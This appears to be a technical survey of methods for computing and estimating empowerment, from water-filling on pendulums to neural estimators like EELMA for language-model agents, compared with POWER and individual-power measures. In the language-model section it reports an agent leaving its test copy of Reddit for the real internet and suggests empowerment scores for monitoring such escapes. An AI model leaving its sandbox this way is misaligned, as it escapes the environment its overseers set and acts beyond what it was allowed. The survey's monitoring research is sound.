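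Sampling also introduces errors. In one test, a controller that maximized empowerment saved a simulated bicycle that was tipping at 20 degrees per second to one side, but failed when it was tipping equally fast to the other. With more samples, it saved the bicycle in both cases.

A cruder method divides the results into bins and counts how often each action's results land in each bin. Salge and colleagues warn that this can greatly overestimate empowerment when samples are scarce. Suppose two actions have exactly the same effect, spread evenly over 1,000 bins, and we draw five results for each. About 39 times out of 40, the two sets will have no bin in common, and the calculation will give 1 bit of empowerment to an agent that has no control. Bin edges also cause errors. If we round positions to the nearest whole number, an agent that can only move by 0.2 seems to have more empowerment at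 1.5 than at 1.0, because it can reach two bins from 1.5.

Reducing the number of sequences is often better. We can drop a sequence without changing the empowerment if its row in the table matches another row or is a weighted average of other rows, because a random choice among those other sequences would have the same effect. Jung and colleagues hold each action for several time steps, which extends the horizon without adding rows but leaves out sequences that switch actions more quickly.

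Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv went further with impoverished empowerment, which Salge and colleagues describe. The method starts with all action sequences of a few steps, keeps those that contribute most to empowerment, and extends only those by a few more steps. With five actions, keeping ten of the five-step sequences and extending each by five steps means examining about 34,000 sequences instead of the 9.8 million in the full ten-step table. A little noise helps by making the selection favour sequences that end far apart over ones that end in neighbouring cells.

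Dropping rows cannot raise the capacity, so if the remaining rows are exact, the result is a lower bound, though it may be far below the true capacity. If the only way into a second room starts from an endpoint that the selection dropped, the score leaves out the whole room. So a low score from a pruned calculation is weak evidence that someone is confined.

### Linear systems and water-filling

In some continuous systems we don't need to list sequences at all. Let $A$ be a vector containing all the control settings over the horizon, and suppose the final reading is

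$$S' = TA + Z,$$

where $T$ is a fixed matrix and $Z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. Some limit on $A$ is necessary, since otherwise the agent could choose settings so far apart that the noise never mattered, and the capacity would be infinite. The usual choice is to require the average squared size of $A$ to be at most $P$. Engineers call $P$ the power of the signal, which has nothing to do with power over people.

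A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $T$ into separate channels. It finds directions in the space of control settings that each move the reading in a direction of their own, at right angles to the rest. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which a change along direction $i$ grows or shrinks on its way to the reading. If $g_i = \sigma_i^2$ is the squared gain and $P_i$ is the share of the power that goes to direction $i$, then

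$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2 (1 + g_i P_i).$$

The best probing distribution is Gaussian, so we only have to choose the shares. Salge and colleagues and some later papers write the singular values where their squares belong, so code that copies their formulas can give wrong results.

The best shares follow a rule called water-filling:

$$P_i = \max\left(0,\; \mu - \frac{1}{g_i}\right),$$

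with $\mu$ set so that the shares add up to $P$. We can picture a tank with an uneven floor, where the floor under direction $i$ has height $1/g_i$ and we pour in an amount $P$ of water. The water collects first where the floor is lowest, which is where the gain is highest. For squared gains of 4 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1, so the first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction. Any further power divides equally between the two. At $P = 10$ the shares are 5.375 and 4.625, and the empowerment is 3.49 bits.

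If the noise is larger in some readings than in others, or correlated between them, we first rescale and rotate the readings so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. This only works if every direction has some noise. If the agent can affect even one noiseless direction, the capacity is infinite.

### How a power limit can reverse a ranking

Suppose two control panels each have two dials and two gauges, and the noise on every gauge has variance 1. On the first panel, one dial moves its gauge by two units for every unit we turn it, and the other dial is disconnected, so the squared gains are 4 and 0. On the second panel, each dial moves its own gauge by about 1.41 units for every unit we turn it, so the squared gains are 2 and 2.

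| Power limit | One strong dial (4, 0) | Two weaker dials (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 2.68 bits | 3.46 bits |

When the limit on signal power is low, the signal barely rises above the noise, so empowerment depends mostly on the direction of action that affects the outcome most strongly. At a high limit, gaining a second independent direction that affects the outcome adds more empowerment than strengthening the effect of the first. Quadrupling an already high limit adds about one bit for each such direction.

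Only the ratio of power to noise affects the score. A power limit of 10 with a noise variance of 20 gives the same result as a limit of 0.5 with a variance of 1. An evaluator who assumes a more precise sensor can therefore reverse the ranking of the two panels, even though the panels and the person using them are unchanged. It makes sense to compute the scores at the lowest and highest plausible ratios, and to call one position more empowered only if it scores higher at both.

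The limit on average squared size comes from radio engineering, where a transmitter has a limited amount of energy. A robot's arm has a maximum acceleration instead. Salge and colleagues think a hard limit like this would often be more realistic, but in 2013 they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under one when there are several controls and the noise is correlated.

### Pendulums

The sampling method and the linear method have both been tested mainly on pendulums. In one experiment by Jung and colleagues, a motor at the pivot was too weak to lift the pendulum in one motion. A controller that always moved to the state with the highest three-step empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there. It moved the pendulum much as a controller optimized for this task did. The simulated pendulum has no natural noise, so nearly every action sequence ends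 in a different state and every state would get the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise, and had to find a suitable amount by trial and error.

Another test used a double pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. The controller swung it up into a handstand and held it there. But the controller could choose a "balance" action that engineers had designed for the handstand position, so the result is weaker evidence for what empowerment can do by itself.

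Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, introduced the linear-Gaussian method as a faster alternative and found that changing the power limit could reverse rankings. At low power, hanging straight down was one of the pendulum's low-scoring states. As they raised the limit, a new ridge of high scores appeared around that state, and it overtook some states that had scored higher. The upright position scored highly at every limit, but the controller looks only one step ahead, and at high power it left the pendulum hanging. Salge and colleagues attribute this to the second singular value, which adds little until the power is high enough. They interpret this as meaning that an agent with a strong motor can wait at the bottom because the motor is powerful enough to reach everything from there.

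The same calculation can therefore lead to swinging the pendulum up or leaving it hanging still, depending on a number the evaluator supplies. Reports that empowerment balances a pendulum are correct for a weak motor and a suitable time step.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, restrict their method to weak agents because a strong one can force whatever outcome it wants. They first compute how the system would move if the agent did nothing. They then work out how a small push at each moment would change the final state, put these sensitivities into the matrix $T$ and apply water-filling. For a single pendulum with a half-second horizon in steps of a millisecond, $T$ has 500 columns but only two singular values. Listing every action sequence would be infeasible, since even two actions per step would give $2^{500}$ of them. Their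 controller brought the pendulum upright in about 13 seconds. It also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, without a ready-made balancing action.

At low enough power, water-filling puts all of it into the direction with the largest gain, so the score depends only on that gain. Tiomkin and colleagues connect this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small disturbances grow in a dynamical system. Low-power empowerment therefore measures how sensitive the system is to the agent's most effective push. This explains why a pendulum scores highly when balanced on end, where a tiny push decides which way it falls. Scoring people this way would rank them by how strongly the world responds to each person's single most effective action, which may not be what we mean by power.

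When several agents share a system, each one's actions disturb the others' sensor readings. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) handle this by water-filling for one agent at a time, treating the others' probing distributions as noise, and repeating until the distributions stop changing. They tested this on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with its own motor and each maximizing its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the other back through the tendon. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand. The motor limits changed the agents' behavior here, which is a different effect from reversing which of two fixed states has higher empowerment.

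Shah and colleagues thus use the probing distribution, which is meant for scoring states, as a stand-in for what the other agents do. This is questionable because an agent's score then falls because of random movements that its neighbours may never make. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this for the robot by averaging over the policies that the neighbours actually follow.

The linear method is exact only for linear systems. It approximates a pendulum well enough over short times, but gets less accurate as the time steps get longer. It is much less suitable for detecting new options. Suppose an agent is standing still a metre from a box. A tiny change in the agent's actions doesn't affect the box, so the box's row in $T$ is all zeros, and the score leaves out everything the agent could do by walking over and pushing it. The same problem applies to most of what we would want to know about a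 person's options, such as whether a door is unlocked or whether somebody will answer the phone.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment in worlds with boxes and doors, but only if we can list the action sequences. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged that it needs too much computation for a robot to run while moving, and used neural networks to approximate the probabilities.

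## Estimating empowerment when the world is too large to enumerate

A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take $2^{400}$ different values, so the channel of an agent with even a tiny camera is too large to write out. Researchers instead let the agent act, record what happens, and train neural networks to estimate the mutual information from the records. These estimates can be wrong in either direction, so we could miss an AI system's growing influence by underestimating its empowerment, or a person's loss of influence by overestimating theirs.

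### Guessing the action from the result

The usual method relies on an inequality that Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, turned into a practical tool. We fix the present state and leave it out of the notation. The entropy $H(A)$ is our uncertainty about the action in bits before we see the result, and $H(A \mid S')$ is the uncertainty that remains on average afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

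$$I(A; S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S').$$

The first term is easy because we choose the action probabilities ourselves. The second requires $p(a \mid s')$, the true probability of each action given the result, which depends on the whole channel. Barber and Agakov replace it with a decoder $q(a \mid s')$, which can be any rule that assigns probabilities to the actions once we know the result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's cannot be negative:

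$$\sum_a p(a \mid s') \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s')}{q(a \mid s')} \ge 0.$$

Averaging this over the results gives $H(A \mid S') \le -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(A \mid S')]$, and therefore

$$I(A; S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(A \mid S')].$$

The right-hand side is smaller than the left by exactly the average divergence, so the two sides are equal when the decoder is correct. We can estimate the right-hand side from sampled actions and their results, without knowing any of the channel's probabilities.

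In the two-action channel from the previous section, action 1 always gives outcome 1, and action 2 gives each outcome half the time. Suppose the agent takes both actions equally often, so $H(A)$ is 1 bit. After outcome 1, the true odds are two to one in favour of action 1, but our decoder gives each action a probability of 1/2. After outcome 2, it correctly gives action 2 a probability of 1. Outcome 1 occurs three times out of four, with a log loss of 1 bit each time, so the estimate is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ bits, compared with the true mutual information of 0.311 bits.

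An overconfident decoder does much worse. If it gives action 1 a probability of 99% after outcome 1, the estimate is −0.67 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative. Barber and Agakov got a few negative values in their experiments and left them out of a plot.

The estimate can also be low because the action probabilities are suboptimal. Even a perfect decoder would give only 0.311 bits here, while the capacity is 0.322 bits, reached with action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. To estimate empowerment, we have to improve the action probabilities as well as the decoder.

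### Training the decoder and the actions together

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) alternates between two steps. The first trains a neural network as the decoder, using records of where the agent started, where it ended up and which actions it took in between. The second adjusts the action probabilities to raise the bound, which favours sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. The term $H(A)$ keeps the agent from settling on the one sequence that is easiest to identify.

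For a fixed decoder, the second step has an exact solution. Let $u(a)$ be the average of $\log_2 q(a \mid s')$ over the results of action $a$. The best probabilities are proportional to $2^{u(a)}$, and the estimate becomes

$$\log_2 \sum_a 2^{u(a)}.$$

If the decoder is exact, this update is the same as in Blahut–Arimoto. With the 50–50 decoder, $u$ is −1 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2, so action 2 gets a probability of 0.59 instead of the correct 0.4, and the estimate rises only to 0.27 bits. A weak decoder therefore lowers the estimate directly and can also steer the agent towards the wrong actions until further training improves the decoder.

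The sum over all sequences is still too long to compute, so Mohamed and Rezende train another network to output the score directly from an image. They also give the entropy term an adjustable weight, which can remove the guarantee that the estimate never exceeds the true empowerment. Suppose an agent has four actions that do nothing, so a perfect decoder gives each a probability of 1/4. The correct estimate is $2 - 2 = 0$ bits, but weighting the entropy by 1.5 makes it $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. The network that outputs the score can also err in either direction.

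Mohamed and Rezende tested their method in grid worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute the exact values. The agent saw only images, had five actions and looked five steps ahead. In a world with two rooms, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was 1.00, and $R^2$ was 0.90. If $R^2$ here measures how close the estimates are to the exact values, the estimates ranked the cells almost perfectly but were somewhat off in size. This is enough for an agent that only has to find the highest-scoring cell, but less satisfactory for reporting empowerment in bits.

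The method was then tested in worlds where no exact value was available. In a world with two rooms and a locked door between them, scores were highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled itself off in a corridor. These results suggest that the method finds sensible places for the agent to be, but they don't show how accurate the scores are.

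### Skills in place of action sequences

Long action sequences are hard to decode, because many of them lead to the same place and an agent following a fixed sequence can't react to surprises. Skill discovery replaces the sequence with a skill, a number from 1 to $K$ that selects one of $K$ policies. The agent picks a skill at random and follows its policy, and training makes the policies' results as easy to tell apart as possible. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) infers the skill from where the agent ends up, while Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) infers it from the states along the way. Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS) instead predicts the next state from the skill.

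Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use the definition from VIC:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\pi} I(Z; S_+ \mid s),$$

where $Z$ is the skill, with all $K$ skills equally likely, and $S_+$ is a later state. The maximization is now over the policies $\pi$ instead of the action probabilities. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a similar definition, and describes the result as the number of bits that the skill can broadcast into the future.

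This makes the score closed-loop, because each policy can react to what the agent senses. It also limits the score to $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ skills. The agent on the open grid could reach 61 cells in five steps, or 5.93 bits, but with 16 skills it scores at most 4. Keeping the skills equally likely lowers the score only slightly if there are enough of them. In the two-action channel, two skills give 0.311 bits, but five skills reach the capacity of 0.322 if three of them take action 1 and two take action 2.

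The score also depends on how well the agent has learned its skills. Garg and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the maximum in the formula, from effective empowerment, the mutual information under the policies the agent currently has. Effective empowerment can't be higher than potential empowerment and may be much lower. An agent in front of an unlocked door has low effective empowerment if it hasn't learned to turn the handle.

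Skill-based scores can also be too high. Suppose there is no noise and the state is continuous, such as a position on a floor. If no two skills' paths share a later state, the state identifies the skill perfectly, even when the paths are very close together. Garg and colleagues show that the score is then always $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of skills and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much weight the distant future gets. With 16 skills and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent in a cupboard and an agent on a football pitch could both score 3.96 bits. Garg and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions, so that only skills with clearly different futures count as different.

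Most skill methods need the agent to try out its skills in the world. Garg and colleagues instead estimate the score from existing records of another policy's behaviour. They train a model to predict which future states each skill would lead to, building long futures out of recorded single steps, and adjust the skills to make those futures more distinct. A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions. This tends to lower the score, and the method largely misses options that never appear in the records. But the score isn't a lower bound, because they compute it from futures sampled from the model. If two skills' predicted futures are more distinct than their real ones, the score is too high.

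### Diversity and noise

A cheaper approach is to run the agent many times and measure how varied its final states are. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the mutual information in a form that shows what this leaves out:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

The first term is the variety of results. The second is noise, the variety that remains once we know the action. A score based only on diversity leaves out the second term, so it is too high by the amount of noise. If someone's only button rolls an eight-sided die, the diversity is 3 bits and the empowerment is 0. Someone with one reliable light switch has 1 bit of each, so the diversity score ranks the person with the die higher.

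Without noise, the second term is zero, and the estimate is instead too low if the agent rarely visits some of the states it can reach. In the earlier example with 99 duplicate actions, acting at random gave only 0.08 of the possible 1 bit.

Measuring diversity by the distance between final states can also rank people in the opposite order to empowerment. Suppose one person can reach two points 100 metres apart and another can reach the nine cells of a small room. The first person's final states have almost 2,000 times the variance, but the first person has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 3.17 bits.

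We can estimate the noise term by training two networks to predict the next state, one with the action as an input and one without it. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) gave agents a bonus equal to the difference between the two networks' losses. If the action carries no information about the next state, both networks should do equally well and the bonus should be zero. But the difference is too large if the network without the action is worse trained, and too small or even negative if the other network is. Massari and colleagues connect the bonus to empowerment only under three assumptions about the networks. Agents with the bonus learned faster than a standard method in two of three grid worlds. This is evidence that the bonus encourages useful exploration, but it doesn't measure how close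 the bonus is to the capacity.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation, writes a command, then reads what happened. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, an empowerment estimator for such agents. In EELMA, the action is the text of a single command, such as an instruction to click a link or type a password, and the outcome is the text the agent sees some steps later. The number of steps is drawn at random so that the near future counts more.

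EELMA estimates effective empowerment, defined here as the mutual information between the agent's own choice of command and the later state, averaged over the situations it meets. An agent that always gave the same command in the same situation would therefore score 0 bits, even if it could have used many others. Song and colleagues vary the agents' behaviour by giving them many different goals.

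Another difficulty is that the estimator doesn't receive the goals. Suppose an agent writes a note that it is going to the kitchen, and then goes there. The note has no effect on anything, but it predicts where the agent will be because it reveals the goal. EELMA would attribute the later steps' influence to the note. This is the same problem as with the curtains and street lamps, and the remedy is again to set some of the commands at random from outside.

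EELMA converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation can end up close together. It then trains networks to identify which text in a batch came later in the same run, when the batch also contains texts from other runs. The networks give the later text two scores, one using the present text and the command and the other using only the present text. The estimate is the average difference between these scores. Each training objective gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

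Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct counts in a 5 by 5 grid world with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Direct counting fails when the same situation can be described in different words, because it treats each wording as a new state. On paraphrased descriptions of the grid world, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting.

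The results for the paraphrased puzzle are harder to interpret. The paper reports a typical error of 0.13 bits per state, but also an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true average of 0.295. Those averages differ by 0.27 bits, which is more than the typical error, and that is impossible if both calculations weight the states the same way. EELMA's estimates may therefore be far too low for this puzzle.

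Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the states. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. Much of this error may come from the scale, since they requested scores from 0 to 10 and the true values were fractions of a bit.

The main claim is that effective empowerment tracks how capable an agent is. Song and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, with four models from 2024 and 2025. They compared the empowerment scores with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four kinds of website, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39.

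Estimated empowerment looks even less closely related to plain task success. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% and had an estimated empowerment of 0.39 bits, while GPT-4o completed 14% and had 0.71 bits. Qwen2.5-32B had high estimated empowerment but did badly on the tasks, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test copy of Reddit and browsed the real internet. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion of the score, but it might be the most useful result in the paper for someone who wants to know whether an agent is getting out of its test environment.

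In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, larger models had higher empowerment scores, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits. The order reversed in the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. The smaller models made up invalid commands and got back many different error messages. Producing different errors is real control over the text the agent sees, so subtracting noise doesn't remove it from the score. Treating all error messages as a single outcome would show how much of the score comes from their variety.

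Simple diversity measures did worse than EELMA overall. The variety of states visited had a rank correlation with reward of 0.16 on WebArena and −0.71 on τ-bench, where EELMA's was 0.71. But the τ-bench figures come from only six points, and another simple measure, the share of visited states that were new, reached 0.60.

EELMA may also be able to flag moments of high influence. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a website and log in as an administrator, which it did in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, since the agent rarely typed a wrong username. This is promising for monitoring, although the researchers already knew which moments to look at. A monitor would also have to avoid flagging thousands of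 ordinary clicks, and comparing valid with invalid logins doesn't test that. The negative score also shows that errors of about a tenth of a bit occur, which is large relative to an effect of 0.27.

Garg and colleagues later adapted EELMA to continuous actions to compare it with their own method. They report that EELMA and the other existing estimators do not work well when the only data are old records of another policy. *Learning to Choose* (2026) applies empowerment to a chain of language-model agents that each pass their output to the next. If any agent misreads or ignores its input, the first agent's choice has less effect on the final result. For example, if each handover reverses a yes-or-no choice one time in ten, like the unreliable robot with the lamp, two handovers reduce the capacity to 0.32 bits.

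### Checking an estimate

Shuffling the outcomes is a good way to detect an estimate that is too high. We collect many trials from the same state and pair each action with the result of a different trial, chosen at random. The actions now carry no information about the results, so the score should be about zero or negative. A diversity score doesn't change, because the set of results is the same. We should also score trials held out from training. Otherwise a large decoder can memorize which action went with which result, and the supposed lower bound can come out too high.

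If a larger decoder network or longer training raises the bound on new trials, the earlier estimate was too low. If the bound doesn't change, the estimate may be close to the mutual information, but the action probabilities may still be far from the ones that maximize it. Measuring the whole error requires a small world with a known capacity, and an estimator that does well there may still fail on web pages.

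| Method | Direction of error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bound | Too low | Stronger decoder |
| Decoder bound with extra weight on entropy | Can be too high | Shuffled outcomes |
| Skill discovery, few or poorly learned skills | Too low | More skills or longer training |
| Skill discovery, continuous states without noise | Too high | Noise added to the actions |
| Diversity of results, noisy world | Too high | Shuffled outcomes |
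| Diversity of results, no noise | Too low | Small world with known capacity |
| Difference between two predictors | Either | Shuffled outcomes and a small world |
| EELMA, as an estimate of effective empowerment | Either | Small world and randomly set commands |
| EELMA, as an estimate of capacity | Usually too low | Small world with known capacity |

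## How empowerment compares with other measures of power

Empowerment counts the results an agent can bring about, regardless of its goals. Other measures start from goals, or compare whole sets of futures without reducing them to a number. Applying each measure to the same small example shows where they differ. In the two-action channel from earlier, action 1 always gives outcome 1, and action 2 gives each outcome half the time. Its empowerment is 0.322 bits.

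### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to settle whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, or whether that worry comes from imagining machines as people. They start from a common view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. They measure the agent's ability to achieve that goal by the optimal value $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$, the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

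Averaging this value over many reward functions almost gives a measure of power, but it has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it starts in, which the agent can't control, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the starting reward and rescale:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

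where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which we draw the reward functions. The result is an average reward per step, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a neighbouring one and stay there, the first state's POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

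For the two-action channel, we assume each outcome lasts forever once it happens. The agent can then expect the larger of $r_1$ and $(r_1 + r_2)/2$ per step. Half the time $r_2$ is the larger reward, by 1/3 on average, and the agent gains half of that difference. Its average reward per step is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.583$, compared with 0.5 for an agent with no choice.

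POWER grows very differently from empowerment as options accumulate, and its growth depends heavily on the assumed distribution of rewards. With uniform rewards, an agent that can reliably bring about any of $k$ outcomes has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$. Going from 100 outcomes to 200 adds one bit of empowerment but only 0.005 of POWER, because the best of 100 random rewards is already close to the maximum. If we instead assume that exactly one outcome in a thousand has any value, and we don't know which, POWER is $k/1000$ and doubles when $k$ does.

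### A partial order over futures

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from an order that needs no distribution. Let $\mathcal{F}(s)$ be the set of all futures the agent can produce from $s$, including those it produces by choosing at random. Then $s$ ranks at least as high as $s'$ if

$$\mathcal{F}(s) \supseteq \mathcal{F}(s'), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad V^*_u(s) \ge V^*_u(s') \text{ for every utility function } u.$$

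Whatever the agent wants, it can do at least as well from the higher-ranked state, so the ranking doesn't require deciding which goals matter. But often two states can't be ranked this way. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel, each of whom has advantages the other lacks.

In the two-action channel, the agent can set the probability of outcome 2 anywhere from 0 to 0.5 by mixing its actions. With two reliable actions, the range would be 0 to 1, and if outcome 1 always occurred, the probability would be fixed at 0. The order therefore ranks the two-action channel below two reliable actions and above always getting outcome 1. It does not rank the two-action channel against one where the probability can range from 0.3 to 1.

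Empowerment never contradicts this order over a single step. An agent with a larger set of possible outcome probabilities has at least as much empowerment, because extra rows in a channel's table can't lower its capacity.

Taken literally, the formal definition of Oberman's order never ranks two different states of the same world, because its futures include the starting state. A utility function that rewards only being in $s'$ is always easier to satisfy from $s'$ than from any other state. This doesn't affect Oberman's main use of the order, which compares the same person in the same state with more or less influence from an AI adviser. For other uses, we should leave the starting state out, as Turner and colleagues do.

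### Individual power and its axioms

Heitzig and Potham want a number for each person that an AI system can compute without knowing what the person actually wants. They first define a capability $C_h^g(s)$ for each possible goal $g$, such as reaching one of a certain set of states. It is the discounted probability that person $h$ would attain $g$ if they pursued it, given how everyone else behaves. Individual power is then

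$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much the measure favours reliable success over long shots. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals and attain any of them for certain has 3 bits.

In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they derive this formula from seven axioms:

- The score depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, and it rises continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect how they rank. Together these requirements force the form $F\left(\sum_g f(C^g)\right)$ for some increasing functions $f$ and $F$.
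- Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing, so $f(0) = 0$.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, so $f$ must curve upwards.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking. Combined with the other requirements, this leaves only $f(x) = x^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$, up to a constant factor.
- If a person acts in two unconnected worlds at once, with one goal in each, their power is the sum of their power in the two worlds. The chance of attaining both goals is the product of the two chances, so the sums multiply, and $F$ has to be a logarithm to turn the product into a sum.

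The preference for reliability is the easiest axiom to dispute. It implies that someone who, if they tried, would have a 90% chance of becoming a doctor or a 10% chance of becoming a lawyer has more power than someone with a 50% chance at each. This is sensible if we know nothing about the person, but anyone who only wants to be a lawyer would rather have the 50% chance.

The axioms allow any $\zeta$ above 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly for symmetry. A person who can pick any of $k$ outcomes for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, and they think a person whose outcome is a fair $k$-way lottery, whatever they do, should have $-\log_2 k$ bits. The lottery gets that score only at $\zeta = 2$. They interpret the negative score as nature holding all the power. It is a matter of taste whether a person whose outcome is left to chance has less power than one whose outcome is fixed, and empowerment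 gives both 0 bits.

### The scores side by side

We can score the two-action channel by individual power, taking each outcome as a goal and ignoring discounting. A fully rational person can attain outcome 1 with probability 1 and outcome 2 with probability 0.5. The score is $\log_2 1.5 = 0.585$ bits with $\zeta = 1$ and $\log_2 1.25 = 0.322$ bits with $\zeta = 2$.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
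|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outcome 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss picks the outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Two-action channel | 0.322 | 0.583 | 0.585 | 0.322 |
| Two reliable actions | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of four lamps | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |

Empowerment and individual power at $\zeta = 2$ match in the two-action channel only by coincidence. For the lamp with the loose contact, which goes wrong one time in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and individual power is 0.70.

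The measures differ most clearly on the ring of lamps, because the person can choose between coin tosses but can't guarantee any particular lamp. Empowerment and POWER give this choice the same value as two reliable buttons. Heitzig and Potham think two certain outcomes are worth more than two coin tosses, so they want $\zeta$ above 1.

However, the 0 bits for the ring depend on listing single lamps as goals. If the goals are "lamp 1 or 2" and "lamp 3 or 4", the person can guarantee either one, and individual power is 1 bit. Individual power can also fall because of details unrelated to the person. If we add an unrelated coin toss to the world and count every combination of outcome and coin as a separate goal, all the capabilities halve while the number of goals doubles. At $\zeta = 2$ this lowers individual power by exactly one bit. POWER for the two-action channel also falls, from 0.583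 to 0.558, if we draw a separate reward for every combination. Empowerment doesn't change, because it subtracts the uncertainty that the coin adds.

*A Fair Objective* acknowledges that a badly chosen set of goals can distort the score, for instance if some goals come in many more variations than others. It suggests making every possible state a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. Empowerment has a similar problem, because it depends on the resolution of the agent's sensors.

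### Why individual power can't be lower than the capacity

For a fully rational person in a one-step world, individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is always at least as high as empowerment, if each outcome is a goal. Let $c(s')$ be the best probability of outcome $s'$ that any action offers, let $Z$ be the sum of these over all the outcomes, and compare each action's results with the distribution $q(s') = c(s')/Z$:

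$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\, Z}{c(s')} \le \log_2 Z.$$

The inequality holds because no action gives $s'$ a higher probability than $c(s')$. The argument for the upper bound in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works for any comparison distribution, so the capacity can't exceed the largest $D(a)$. The quantity $\log_2 Z$ is the individual power.

The axioms rule out $\zeta = 1$, though, and for higher values the guarantee is weaker. Individual power is then at least

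$$\max_{p(a)} \left[ I(A; S' \mid s) - (\zeta - 1)\, H(S' \mid A, s) \right],$$

which subtracts the noise $H(S' \mid A, s)$ again, $\zeta - 1$ times over. In the two-action channel at $\zeta = 2$, this lower bound is only 0.087 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures more generally through goal revelation, the information that the course of events gives about a person's goal.

### Menus and mistakes

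Heitzig and Potham let capability depend on how people actually behave, including their mistakes. In their example, a person chooses from a menu of $k$ options, each leading to a different outcome. Someone who wants a particular option picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. At $\beta = 3$, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. Individual power peaks near $k = (e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, or 19 options if $\zeta = 2$.

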